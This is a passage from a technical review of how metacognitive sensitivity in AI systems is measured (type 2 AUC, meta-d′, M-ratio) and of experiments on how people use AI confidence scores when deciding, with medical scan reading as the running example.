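All nine M-ratios are below 1, so every model's confidence fell short of the ideal for its level of performance. The sentiment task gives the cleanest comparison because the three models have almost the same d′ on it. On that task, GPT-5 and Mistral have clearly higher M-ratios than DeepSeek.

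The two measures diverge when the same model does different tasks. GPT-5's type 2 AUC falls from 0.87 on sentiment to 0.73 on source, which looks like a large loss of metacognitive sensitivity, but its M-ratio hardly changes. Across the nine combinations of model and task, type 2 AUC and d′ have a rank correlation of 0.9. Servajean and Servajean also found a pair of combinations that type 2 AUC and M-ratio rank in opposite orders. DeepSeek on sentiment has a higher type 2 AUC than Mistral on source (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77).

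Servajean and Servajean attribute this reversal to the difference in d′, but the rating scale probably matters too. The models used the whole scale only in the sentiment task, and elsewhere Mistral used essentially two of the five ratings. Right and wrong answers with the same rating count as ties, which pull the type 2 AUC towards 0.5. On a fine-grained scale, DeepSeek's meta-d′ of 2.25 would correspond to a type 2 AUC of about 0.83, and Mistral's 1.77 to about 0.77. The gap would then be 0.06, less than half of what they measured.

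When the models did the same task, the two measures mostly agreed, even in the missing-word task, where GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of the others. A hospital choosing between models for a single job might therefore reach the same decision with either measure. The correction matters more for comparing figures from different tests, which readers of published papers usually have to do.

A second set of experiments measured the criterion when the prompt warned that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong. In the sentiment task, GPT-5's criterion was 0.25 without a warning, −0.63 with a warning about one answer and 0.93 with a warning about the other. With each warning, the model needed more evidence before giving the risky answer. The other two models' criteria mostly shifted in the same direction, though usually by less. Type 2 AUC depends on the criterion as well as on d′,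 so a prompt that stresses the danger of missing a tumour could change a model's type 2 AUC even if its confidence reflected the evidence just as well as before.

### How well the correction works

The most thorough check of these measures comes from research on people. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on six large datasets from two-choice perception tasks. To test whether they measured metacognition at all, he altered some of the confidence ratings, lowering them by one point for correct answers and raising them for errors, and all 17 measures fell.

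He then compared hard and easy versions of the same task. On the easy versions, type 2 AUC was higher by 2.29 standard deviations on average, and uncorrected meta-d′ was higher by 2.47. The M-ratio, which divides meta-d′ by d′, was lower by 0.18, a slight overcorrection. Subtracting d′ instead overcorrected more, by 0.58.

The M-ratio was less successful at excluding the effect of people's general tendency to give high or low ratings. When Rahnev recoded the ratings to make them higher overall, the M-ratio rose by 0.27 standard deviations and type 2 AUC by 0.51. Language models often give nearly all their answers high confidence, so this weakness could affect comparisons between them. Rahnev still considers the M-ratio a good default because no other measure is clearly better. He advises checking the result with a second measure and using the M-ratio when d′ is above 1, because dividing by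 a number close to zero makes the ratio unstable. He also warns against assuming that an M-ratio below 1 means evidence was lost between the decision and the rating.

One reason for that warning is that difficulty can vary within a test. Ershadmanesh, Gholamzadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Metacognitive efficiency in learned value-based choice* that the M-ratio corrects properly for accuracy only if difficulty is constant, and tends to be too high otherwise. If a test mixes obvious and subtle tumours, an observer can separate right from wrong answers partly by being more confident about the obvious ones, while d′ averages over both kinds. Patients' scans vary in difficulty, and so do the sentences Servajean and Servajean used. Their M-ratios of 0.65 to 0.90 may therefore make the models look closer to ideal than they are.

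### Tasks with more than two answers

Meta-d′ assumes a choice between two options, but many medical questions have four or five options or require a free-text answer. Servajean and Servajean note that researchers can still apply meta-d′ by relabelling every answer as "correct" or "incorrect", but that this may violate its assumptions.

An early version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) calculated M-ratios for free-text answers to trivia questions, but Cacioli later withdrew the ratios. He had taken both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence against correctness, because the task had no two-way decision from which to calculate d′ separately. Their ratio was therefore bound to be close to 1, however informative the confidence was.

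He replaced the M-ratio with a measure from information theory that works for any kind of answer:

$$\text{meta-}I_{2r} = \frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

The numerator is how much the confidence score reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. The denominator is that uncertainty before anyone looks at the confidence score. System A, which gave every scan 80% confidence, would score 0, and System B, whose errors all had lower confidence than its correct answers, would score 1.

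This measure doesn't assume normal distributions, but its scores still depend on accuracy. The ideal observers with a d′ of 1 and 2 would score about 0.06 and 0.19, though both use their evidence perfectly. Servajean and Servajean mention a measure of this family as an alternative to meta-d′, but this version is a poor substitute for the M-ratio, at least on two-choice tasks.

Cacioli tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and took confidence from their token probabilities. On 5,000 trivia questions, the least accurate model, Llama-3-Base, was right 48% of the time and had the highest type 2 AUC (0.85). The most accurate, Gemma-2, was right 63% of the time and had the lowest (0.76), so type 2 AUC doesn't always rise with accuracy. One likely reason is that guesses at free-text questions are rarely right, so even a weak model has few lucky answers. But four small models are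 too few to establish a rule, and on a second set of questions Cacioli found no relationship between accuracy and his measure.

All four models also had their lowest meta-$I_{2r}$ on science and technology questions, so a result from general trivia may overstate a model's metacognitive sensitivity in a technical field.

Models also tend to reuse a few numbers when they state their confidence, which makes comparison harder. According to Cacioli, more than 78% of the ratings on a 0–100 scale in Dai's *Rescaling confidence* (2026) fell on three round values. The scale therefore worked much like one with three steps. Servajean and Servajean add that changing the number of steps can change a model's metacognitive efficiency, so M-ratios from different scales may not be comparable.

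### Which measure a clinician needs

A doctor with one patient benefits when a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, whether because the system judges its answers well or because the task is easy for it. The uncorrected type 2 AUC is therefore a better guide for the doctor than a corrected one, since the correction is meant to make comparisons between models fair, which matters little to that doctor. The uncorrected measure also reflects the harm done by bunched ratings. A system that uses only two confidence levels can't put 100 scans in order for a second reading, even if its M-ratio is high.

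In Cacioli's tests, the best model to use depended on both overall accuracy and type 2 AUC. He kept the half of each model's trivia answers with the highest confidence and discarded the rest. Accuracy rose most for Llama-3-Base, from 47.8% to 74.0%, and least for Gemma-2, from 62.7% to 80.1%. Llama-3-Instruct had the best result, rising from 58.4% to 82.8%, even though Gemma-2 had the highest overall accuracy and Llama-3-Base had the highest type 2 AUC.

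The M-ratio is more useful to developers because it indicates what they could improve. In the sentiment task, DeepSeek was as good as GPT-5 at telling positive from negative texts, but its M-ratio was 0.69, compared with 0.86 for GPT-5. DeepSeek's developers might be able to make its confidence more informative without improving its answers. If its M-ratio were close to 1, they would probably have to improve the answers first.

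Trinh, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection*, used meta-d′ to choose between models while they were running. Two image classifiers labelled the same photographs, and a program chose which classifier's label to use for each one. The choice was based on each classifier's confidence in the current image and its meta-d′ over the previous 100 images, recalculated every 50 images. After each choice, the program received the correct label and adjusted its policy. The researchers didn't divide meta-d′ by d′, which makes sense because the program had to identify the classifier whose confidence was more informative, whatever the reason.

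On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the combination was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the better classifier alone after 1,000 images. With more accurate models and a wider mix of pictures, the gain after 4,000 images was 0.1 points for one pair and 1.0 for another. These comparisons don't show how much meta-d′ contributed, because a program given only the confidence scores might have done as well. The task also has ten categories, which violates the assumption that there are only two choices. A hospital could not easily use the method because the program needs the correct label after every image.

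### How many errors a test needs

An analyst can calculate the uncertainty of a type 2 AUC with a formula that James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published in 1982 for diagnostic AUCs. For an AUC of $A$, from $n_C$ correct and $n_I$ incorrect answers, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_C-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_I-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_C\,n_I}}$$

with $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. $Q_1$ estimates how often two random correct answers both have higher confidence than a random error, and $Q_2$ how often one correct answer has higher confidence than two random errors.

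Suppose a system answers 200 questions, gets 180 right and 20 wrong, and has a type 2 AUC of 0.75. The standard error is 0.048, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.66 to 0.84. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would score at the lower end of that interval, and one with a d′ of 2 would score below the upper end. If two systems took separate tests of this size, their type 2 AUCs would have to differ by about 0.13 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

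Most of this uncertainty comes from having only 20 errors. With unlimited correct answers, the interval would still run from 0.67 to 0.83. Ten times as many questions, with 200 errors, would narrow it to between 0.72 and 0.78. The more accurate a system is, the more cases it takes to collect that many errors.

Estimating the M-ratio precisely can take far more data. Mistral made roughly 2,700 errors on the 10,000 sentences of the missing-word task, yet the 95% interval for its M-ratio runs from 0.58 to 0.81. Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person, and ideally 400 for comparing individuals. But psychologists usually average over many people, whereas a test of one language model is more like a study with a single participant. Even with 400 trials, people's M-ratios agreed poorly from one day to another (the reliability was 0.42, where 1 is perfect).

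Larger samples don't fix marking errors. Cacioli first used a program that marked many correct answers wrong because they were inside longer sentences. For one model, it rejected 53% of the answers that human judges accepted. After he corrected the marking, Mistral-7B fell from first to third of the four models on his measure, and the perfect inverse relationship between accuracy and metacognitive information disappeared.

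## A dot-counting experiment that varied accuracy and metacognitive sensitivity separately

Real AI systems often differ in both accuracy and metacognitive sensitivity, so comparing them can't show how much each helps users. Li and Steyvers varied the two separately, first in a mathematical model and then in an experiment. In both, they found that people can do better with the less accurate of two AI systems if its confidence is a better guide to its errors.

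### The model

A person answers a question, sees the AI's answer and confidence, and then chooses between the two answers. The AI is right with probability $\theta$. Its confidence comes from one of two distributions, depending on whether its answer is right or wrong. Both are logit-normal, which means that the log-odds of the confidence, $\text{logit}(c) = \log\frac{c}{1-c}$, follow a normal distribution. The two distributions have the same spread, $\sigma$, but the average is $\mu_1$ for right answers and $\mu_0$ for wrong ones. The distance between them determines the type 2 AUC:

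$$d = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

A $d$ of 0 gives an AUC of 0.5, a $d$ of 1 gives 0.76, and a $d$ of 3.29 gives 0.99. This $d$ is not d′. In the model behind meta-d′, the same evidence produces both the answer and the confidence, but here $\theta$ and $d$ are independent, so an AI can often be wrong and still have nearly perfect metacognitive sensitivity.

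Suppose the person has the same chance, $c_h$, of being right on every question. The person should switch to the AI's answer when that answer, given its confidence, is more likely to be right than their own. Bayes' rule gives the confidence level, $c^*$, at which the two are equally likely to be right:

$$\text{logit}(c^*) = \frac{\sigma^2\,[\text{logit}(c_h)-\text{logit}(\theta)]}{\mu_1-\mu_0} + \frac{\mu_1+\mu_0}{2}$$

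If a person is right 55% of the time and an AI is right 66% of the time, with $\mu_0=-0.5$, $\mu_1=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$, the switch point is 39%. The AI is underconfident there, because its answers with 39% confidence are right 55% of the time. The person should therefore follow any answer with confidence above 39%.

The joint accuracy under this rule is

$$P = c_h\,[\theta\,\Phi(r) + (1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)] + \theta\,[1-\Phi(r)]$$

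$$r = \frac{\text{logit}(c_h)-\text{logit}(\theta)}{d} - \frac{d}{2}$$

$\Phi(r)$ is the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the switch point, and $\Phi(r+d)$ is the share of its wrong answers that fall below it. The first term covers the questions where the person keeps their own answer, and the second covers those where they correctly follow the AI.

For a person who is right 55% of the time, the formula gives these results over 1,000 questions:

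| | AI with accuracy 0.66, AUC 0.76 | AI with accuracy 0.55, AUC 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Person keeps own answer | 286 | 455 |
| Right among these | 157 | 250 |
| Person takes AI's answer | 714 | 545 |
| Right among these | 549 | 523 |
| Right in total | 706 | 773 |

The second AI makes more errors than the first (450 compared with 340), but the person follows far fewer of them because 428 fall below the switch point, compared with 175 of the first AI's. The second AI would keep its advantage until its accuracy dropped to about 40%.

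An AUC of 0.99 is extreme; the highest that Servajean and Servajean measured in their three language models was 0.87. An AI with an AUC of 0.87 would need an accuracy of about 58% to match the first AI in the table. Raising the AUC from 0.76 to 0.87 therefore helps this person about as much as 8 more percentage points of accuracy would.

Li and Steyvers also let the person's confidence vary between questions. Someone who is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the rest, and knows which are which, would reach about 0.74 with the first AI instead of 0.71.

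The less accurate AI has no advantage if the person is almost never right. The AI's answer is then the better choice even when its confidence is low, so the person should always follow it, and joint accuracy equals the AI's accuracy regardless of its metacognitive sensitivity. Li and Steyvers describe this as a person performing at chance, but their calculation gives the person only a 1% chance of being right, while guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. With a person who guesses, the first AI in the table is the better partner (0.66 against 0.64), but an AI with an accuracy of 0.60 and an AUC of 0.99 would reach a joint accuracy of 0.68, because a guess is better than an answer that is almost certainly wrong. The reversal is impossible only when the AI's least confident answers are at least as likely to be right as the person's.

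### The experiment

Li and Steyvers recruited 110 people in the United States through an online platform. Each trial showed a three-second animation of coloured dots moving down the screen. One of four colours had 150 dots and the others had 100 each. Participants picked the colour they thought was most common and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could revise their own answer and rating. At the end of every trial, they saw the correct answer.

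Each person did 100 trials with one of five AI assistants, and each assistant had 21 to 23 users. Four assistants were right 66% of the time. Li and Steyvers chose this accuracy because it was high enough to be useful but not so high that people would follow the AI uncritically. The fifth was right 55% of the time, about as often as people without help in pilot studies.

The last column below applies the formula to each group's accuracy before advice.

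| AI accuracy | Type 2 AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Even the assistant with uninformative confidence raised accuracy by ten points, because it was right more often than the participants, who could copy its answers. Among the four equally accurate assistants, final accuracy rose with AUC. In Li and Steyvers's regression, which accounted for whether each person's first answer was right, going from an AUC of 0.50 to 0.99 slightly more than doubled the odds of a correct final answer.

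People did as well with the 55% assistant as with the best of the 66% assistants, and better than with the other three. With those three, the odds of a correct final answer were 0.49 times the odds with the 55% assistant when the AUC was 0.50, 0.56 times when it was 0.76, and 0.74 times when it was 0.89. All three differences were statistically significant. These ratios correspond to somewhat larger gaps than the averages in the table because the analysis also adjusted for first answers and for differences between participants.

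Higher metacognitive sensitivity also made it more likely that a person and an AI together would beat either one alone. Across the four assistants with 66% accuracy, the odds of this were about seven times as high at an AUC of 0.99 as at 0.50. The 95% interval is wide, from about 2 to 25, because each group had so few people. The pair's average margin over the better of the two alone also grew by about ten percentage points.

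### When the person and the AI fail on the same cases

The formula assumes that the person is equally accurate whether the AI is right or wrong. The experiment probably came close to meeting this assumption, because every animation had the same numbers of dots and none was designed to be harder than the rest. Medical scans vary much more in difficulty. A radiologist and an AI system can both miss a faint tumour, and then the AI's low confidence is justified but the radiologist's own answer is no better.

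Suppose the person is still right on 55% of all questions, but on fewer of those that the AI gets wrong. If the switch points stay the same, and the person's accuracy doesn't otherwise depend on the AI's confidence, the joint accuracies change as follows:

| Person's accuracy on the AI's errors | With the AI at 0.66, AUC 0.76 | With the AI at 0.55, AUC 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% (independent errors) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
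| 35% | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 0% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The less accurate AI loses more because nearly all of its benefit comes from the person correcting its errors. Its lead disappears when the person corrects fewer than about 32% of them. In the bottom row, the person would do better to ignore the first AI's confidence and always follow its answers, which would give an accuracy of 0.66.

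How much people and AI systems overlap is something researchers can measure. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had 145 people and five image classifiers label photographs distorted with noise. They estimated the correlation, $\rho$, between the scores that two labellers give to the same image, once the true label is taken into account. It was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. In their model, two equally accurate partners together have evidence stronger than one partner's by a factor of

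$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

With no correlation, this is 1.41, the same value as in the formula that Bahrami and colleagues tested on pairs of people. It falls to 1.20 at a correlation of 0.4 and 1.08 at 0.7. A correlation of 0.4 about halves the gain, but an equally accurate classifier is still a better second opinion than another person. The classifiers were older networks such as AlexNet, and newer systems' errors may be either more or less similar to people's.

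The confidence scores helped despite the overlap. On the noisiest images, combined accuracy was 74.8% with both parties' confidence and 70.1% without the classifier's. On the clearest images, it was 93.3% with both and 91.1% without the classifier's.

Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, used the same data to test their formula. They paired people with 20 versions of the classifiers and used a statistical rule, not the people, to pick the answer that was more likely to be right. The formula's predictions of how well the pairs would do had a correlation of 0.92 with the actual results. But the AI's metacognitive sensitivity had only about half the predicted effect, with a regression coefficient of 0.07 instead of 0.15. Shared errors are a likely reason, though the formula's other simplifications may also contribute. People's metacognitive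 sensitivity had a similar effect, with a coefficient of 0.06.

A person who ignores the overlap between their evidence and the AI's can lose more accuracy than the AI's advice adds. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes this as mistaking agreement for independent support, and its model of such a person counts the shared evidence twice. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when this makes AI advice harmful. If the person gives the AI full weight, the advice can become harmful when they already have more than half of the AI's evidence, and a weak AI does the most harm. The paper's formula implies that someone who is right 76% of the time would drop to about 75% with an AI that is right 69% of the time and has 90% of its evidence in common with them.

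Kong and colleagues then estimated the overlap in data from online workers who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, both now old models. The workers already had about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's. Across both models, the overlap was about 20% in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. Here the larger problem was that the workers trusted the AI too little, giving it only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Kong and colleagues warn that these estimates may not carry over to medicine. A hospital could make its own estimates by recording the doctor's judgement with and without AI, the AI's judgement, and the truth.

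Knowing the overlap would allow a better rule for combining the two judgements. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* estimates the correlation from past cases instead of assuming independence. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that a person can guarantee an improvement when the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the person's, meaning the AI tends to do well where the person does badly.

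### From dots to scans

Many scan readings are a choice between two verdicts, such as cancer and no cancer. That limits how far the result applies, because anyone who knows one verdict is wrong also knows the right one. If the assistant with 55% accuracy and an AUC of 0.99 gave yes-or-no verdicts, its developers could reverse the low-confidence ones and raise its accuracy to about 95% without a doctor's help.

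A yes-or-no system that always gives the likelier verdict can't have a type 2 AUC above $1.5 - 1/(2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is its accuracy. For example, if a system is right on 66 of 100 scans, its confidence is most informative when it is certain and right on 32 scans and guesses on the other 68, getting half of them right. Its AUC is then 0.74. An AUC of 0.99 would require an accuracy of at least 98%. Four of the five assistants in the experiment could therefore exist only in tasks with more than two answers, such as choosing among several possible diseases.

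A less accurate system can still help more within this limit. If a doctor is right on 65% of scans, regardless of whether the system is right on them, the system just described could raise the doctor's accuracy to 76%. The doctor would follow it on the 32 certain scans and ignore it on the rest. A system that was right on 70 of 100 scans but gave the same confidence on all of them would raise the doctor's accuracy only to 70%.

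Low accuracy and high metacognitive sensitivity are also rarely found together outside yes-or-no tasks. Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and sensitivity in 102 versions of open language models on a reading-comprehension test, and 0.90 in 20 versions of image classifiers. The exceptions included three Llama models with low accuracy and high AUCs.

The formula also assumes that people know how often they are right. Suppose a person is right 55% of the time but believes it is 80%. They will keep too many of their own answers. With the AI that is right 66% of the time (AUC 0.76), their joint accuracy drops from 71% to 65%, slightly worse than always following the AI. With the AI that is right 55% of the time (AUC 0.99), joint accuracy stays at about 77%, because nearly all the AI's right answers have high enough confidence for even this person to accept them. High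 metacognitive sensitivity can therefore partly make up for a doctor's overconfidence. INFORMS's press release *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026) describes a *Management Science* study which found that workers gain most from AI when they understand their own strengths and limitations.

People must also know how the AI's confidence relates to its accuracy. In the earlier example, the right point to switch to the AI's answer was a displayed confidence of 39%. Someone who took the displayed confidence at face value would switch only above 55%, and their accuracy would be 0.69 instead of 0.71.

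Li and Steyvers count every error equally, although they note that the model could weight errors differently. Suppose a missed cancer is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, and a doctor who has considered the AI's verdict thinks there is a 10% chance of cancer. "No cancer" is more likely to be correct, but clearing the patient has an expected harm of 0.1 × 20 = 2, compared with 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for ordering more tests. The doctor should clear the patient only if the chance of cancer is below about 5%. The doctor should therefore require much higher confidence from the AI to clear a patient than to order more tests, so the two verdicts need different switch points. The type 2 AUC also treats the two errors alike, so it could be the same for a system whose confident errors are missed cancers and one whose confident errors are false alarms.

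Participants saw the right answer within moments, 100 times in a row, and could learn from this how much to trust the assistant. Radiologists seldom learn the right answer so quickly. Li and Steyvers gave all five groups this feedback, so their experiment didn't test how much of the benefit would remain without it.

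## Experiments on whether people follow confident AI advice

People who don't find out whether an AI's answers were right may have little besides its confidence to judge them by. Lee and colleagues base their proposal partly on the claim that people trust a system more when its confidence is high, even if its answers are no more accurate.

Following confident AI advice is reasonable if the AI's confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. It becomes a problem when confidence is unrelated to whether the answer is right, or when people assume the system is confident when it isn't. Researchers have mostly tested this on online workers and students, not clinicians.

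### Confidence scores that changed reliance but not accuracy

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment in which 72 online workers guessed whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Each case listed eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation. Participants also saw, for each fact, how many out of ten people with that attribute earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases, participants judged 40 more, gaining 5 cents for a correct final answer and losing 2 cents for a wrong one.

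Participants first made their own prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. Half of them saw the AI's confidence as a message saying how many times out of ten it was right on similar people. After each case, everyone learned whether they and the AI had been right.

The researchers took equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%. The AI was well calibrated and got 75% of these cases right, which implies a type 2 AUC of about 0.7. Participants got 65% right on their own.

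Participants who saw the AI's confidence scores switched to its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch slightly less when it was below 60%. Without the scores, people switched about equally often at every level. Some participants had to decide, without seeing the AI's prediction, whether to hand a case over to the AI, and they used the scores in the same way. Yet final accuracy was no higher with the scores than without them.

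Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for people and for the AI. When the AI's confidence was high, participants usually agreed with it already, so extra trust changed few answers. When its confidence was low, participants gained nothing by relying on their own judgment, because they were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level. In the dot-counting experiment, by contrast, people could often correct the AI's errors.

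A yes-or-no task makes this problem worse. A calibrated AI that always gives the likelier verdict is right at least half the time even when its confidence is lowest, so to improve on it, a person needs some knowledge that the AI lacks. Zhang and colleagues tried to give participants such knowledge by withholding marital status, the most informative fact, from one version of the AI and telling them so. These participants trusted the AI as much as the others did. They had little reason to trust it less, since the restricted version was almost as accurate as the full one on ordinary cases (83% against 84%).

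The experiment could have missed a small benefit. It had 1,440 trials with confidence scores and 1,440 without, so a gain of two or three percentage points might not have been distinguishable from chance.

In a follow-up, nine more people saw a chart instead of a confidence score. The chart showed how much each fact had raised or lowered the AI's prediction. They switched about equally often at every confidence level, like the people who had seen neither. The group was very small, but the result doesn't support the idea that explanations help users spot doubtful predictions.

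### What readers infer from a language model's explanation

Language models usually give an answer and an explanation without a confidence score, so readers have to judge from the text how likely the answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in the same answers. The study used three models that are now old. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions.

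For the multiple-choice questions, internal confidence was the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter. For the trivia questions, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability of "true". In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with the model's answers and normal explanations. They estimated the probability that each answer was right without seeing the model's internal confidence.

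| Model | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers did so only slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. Readers who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% were not reliably better than other readers at judging GPT-3.5's answers.

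Steyvers and colleagues have two untested ideas about why the explanations sound surer than the model's internal confidence warrants. The first is that people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so the training stage in which they choose between outputs may favour text that is too convincing. The second is that a model writes its explanation after its answer, so the most probable next words are ones that support the answer, even if the model gave that answer a low probability.

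Internal confidence is still an imperfect guide to whether an answer is correct. A review in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) found that AUCs on realistic factual questions clustered between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also mean withholding more than half of its correct ones. Even an explanation that conveyed the model's internal confidence exactly would leave readers unsure whether many answers were correct.

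### Wording chosen without regard to accuracy

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues prompted the models to say in their explanations that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Each question appeared about equally often in each version, whatever the model's internal confidence, so readers couldn't tell from the wording whether the answer was right. The 179 readers were still more confident in the "somewhat sure" versions than in the "not sure" ones, and most confident in the "sure" ones. This held for all three models.

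This is strong evidence for the claim that Lee and colleagues rely on, because only the explanation changed while the question and answer stayed the same. The readers had no feedback, and an expression of doubt is normally worth heeding, so the result doesn't show that they were careless.

Long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) also raised readers' confidence more than short ones (34 words), and short ones raised it more than a single sentence of about nine words that gave only the answer and how sure the model was. The extra text didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, and the evidence moderately favoured no difference.

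The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the trials where the two happened to match, such as those where a low-confidence answer came with "not sure". On these trials, readers' confidence was better calibrated than with the normal explanations and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Readers might do even better with a model whose wording always matched its confidence, because they could learn to rely on that wording.

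Judging the model's answers better didn't help readers answer more accurately themselves. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. As in the census experiment, people could recognize a doubtful answer without knowing a better one. That ability would be more useful to someone who could look up the answer or ask a colleague.

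### The same choices from a person and an AI

People may also attribute confidence to an AI that has expressed none. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments with online participants. In most of them, people watched another agent make a series of choices and rated how confident it seemed, from 0 to 100. The researchers described the agent as either a person or an AI, but generated its choices and response times in the same way for both.

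| Task | Participants | Confidence attributed to the person | Confidence attributed to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a faint pattern (human-like behaviour, "robot") | 113 | 46 | 54 |
| Find a faint pattern (machine-like behaviour, "robot") | 109 | 52 | 64 |
| Find a faint pattern (machine-like behaviour, "computer algorithm") | 56 | 48 | 57 |
| Say which country has more or fewer people | 59 | 59 | 63 |
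| Name the emotion on a face | 60 | 70 | 70 |

Participants generally attributed more confidence to faster answers and, in the pattern tasks, to correct ones. In the first experiment, the gap in attributed confidence between the robot and the person was largest at the start and shrank as participants watched more choices.

The gap seems to come from beliefs about what AI is good at, which would explain why it disappeared when the task was to recognize emotions. To test this, the researchers had 57 people watch two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. In a second round, both were right about 65% of the time, but participants still attributed more confidence to the one that had done better before (59 against 55).

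Another experiment tested whether the label also affects behaviour. Fifty-two people made their own choices in the pattern task, saw another agent's choice without a confidence rating, and could then change their own. When the two choices differed, the odds of switching were about four times as high if people were told the advice came from an algorithm. Colombatto and Fleming registered their plans for these experiments between December 2022 and September 2024, and people's expectations of AI may have changed since.

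In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, 295 people were given guidance while judging whether faces were real or computer-generated. On average, they agreed with the guidance on 48.4 of 80 faces when it supposedly came from an AI and on 46.9 when it supposedly came from people, but this difference was not reliable.

That paper also concludes that people used the guidance strategically, but the guidance seems to have swayed them about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. The paper bases its conclusion on the fact that people agreed with the guidance on 30.3 of the 40 faces where it was right and only 17.3 of the 40 where it was wrong. But people in an earlier study got 67% of such faces right with no guidance. At that rate, a participant who ignored the guidance would still agree with it on about 27 of the 40 faces where it was right and 13 of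 the 40 where it was wrong. The guidance therefore added about four agreements in each group, and people's overall accuracy was 66%, no better than without it.

### What people learn from feedback

Feedback can make people more selective about advice. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 46 people in Milan judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and rated their confidence. They then saw an artificial adviser's judgement and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the true direction. A judgement counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true direction.

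Each participant completed 54 trials with each of seven advisers. The researchers based the advisers on the participant's own results and changed one trait at a time. For instance, one adviser was exactly as accurate as the participant, but its average confidence was 20 percentage points higher. Another matched the participant's accuracy and average confidence, but its confidence was much higher when it was right than when it was wrong. The correlation between its confidence and correctness was 0.7, which corresponds to a type 2 AUC of roughly 0.9.

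The researchers measured an adviser's influence by how far people moved towards its judgement, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Ten extra points of average confidence raised influence by 0.028, and ten extra points of accuracy raised it by 0.029. People gave an adviser's average confidence about as much weight as its accuracy, although average confidence had no bearing on whether the adviser was right.

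Participants partly corrected for confidence scores that were too high or too low, but still took them too much at face value. Their adjustment for an adviser's general level of confidence was about 40% as large as that of a statistical model that made the best possible use of the same information.

Participants were better at using changes in confidence from one trial to the next. They moved further towards an adviser's answer when its confidence was unusually high, especially if its confidence was a better guide to accuracy than their own. Their accuracy rose by 11 points with the adviser whose confidence was most informative, compared with an average of 9 points across all seven advisers.

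Overall, however, people used the advice too little. Their average influence score was 0.36, when 0.5 would have been right for advisers who were on average as accurate as they were. They gave their own confidence close to the right weight but gave the adviser's much too little. This reduced their accuracy most with the best advisers. The statistical model would have beaten their accuracy by 12 points with the adviser that was more accurate than they were, and by 8 points with the one whose confidence was most informative.

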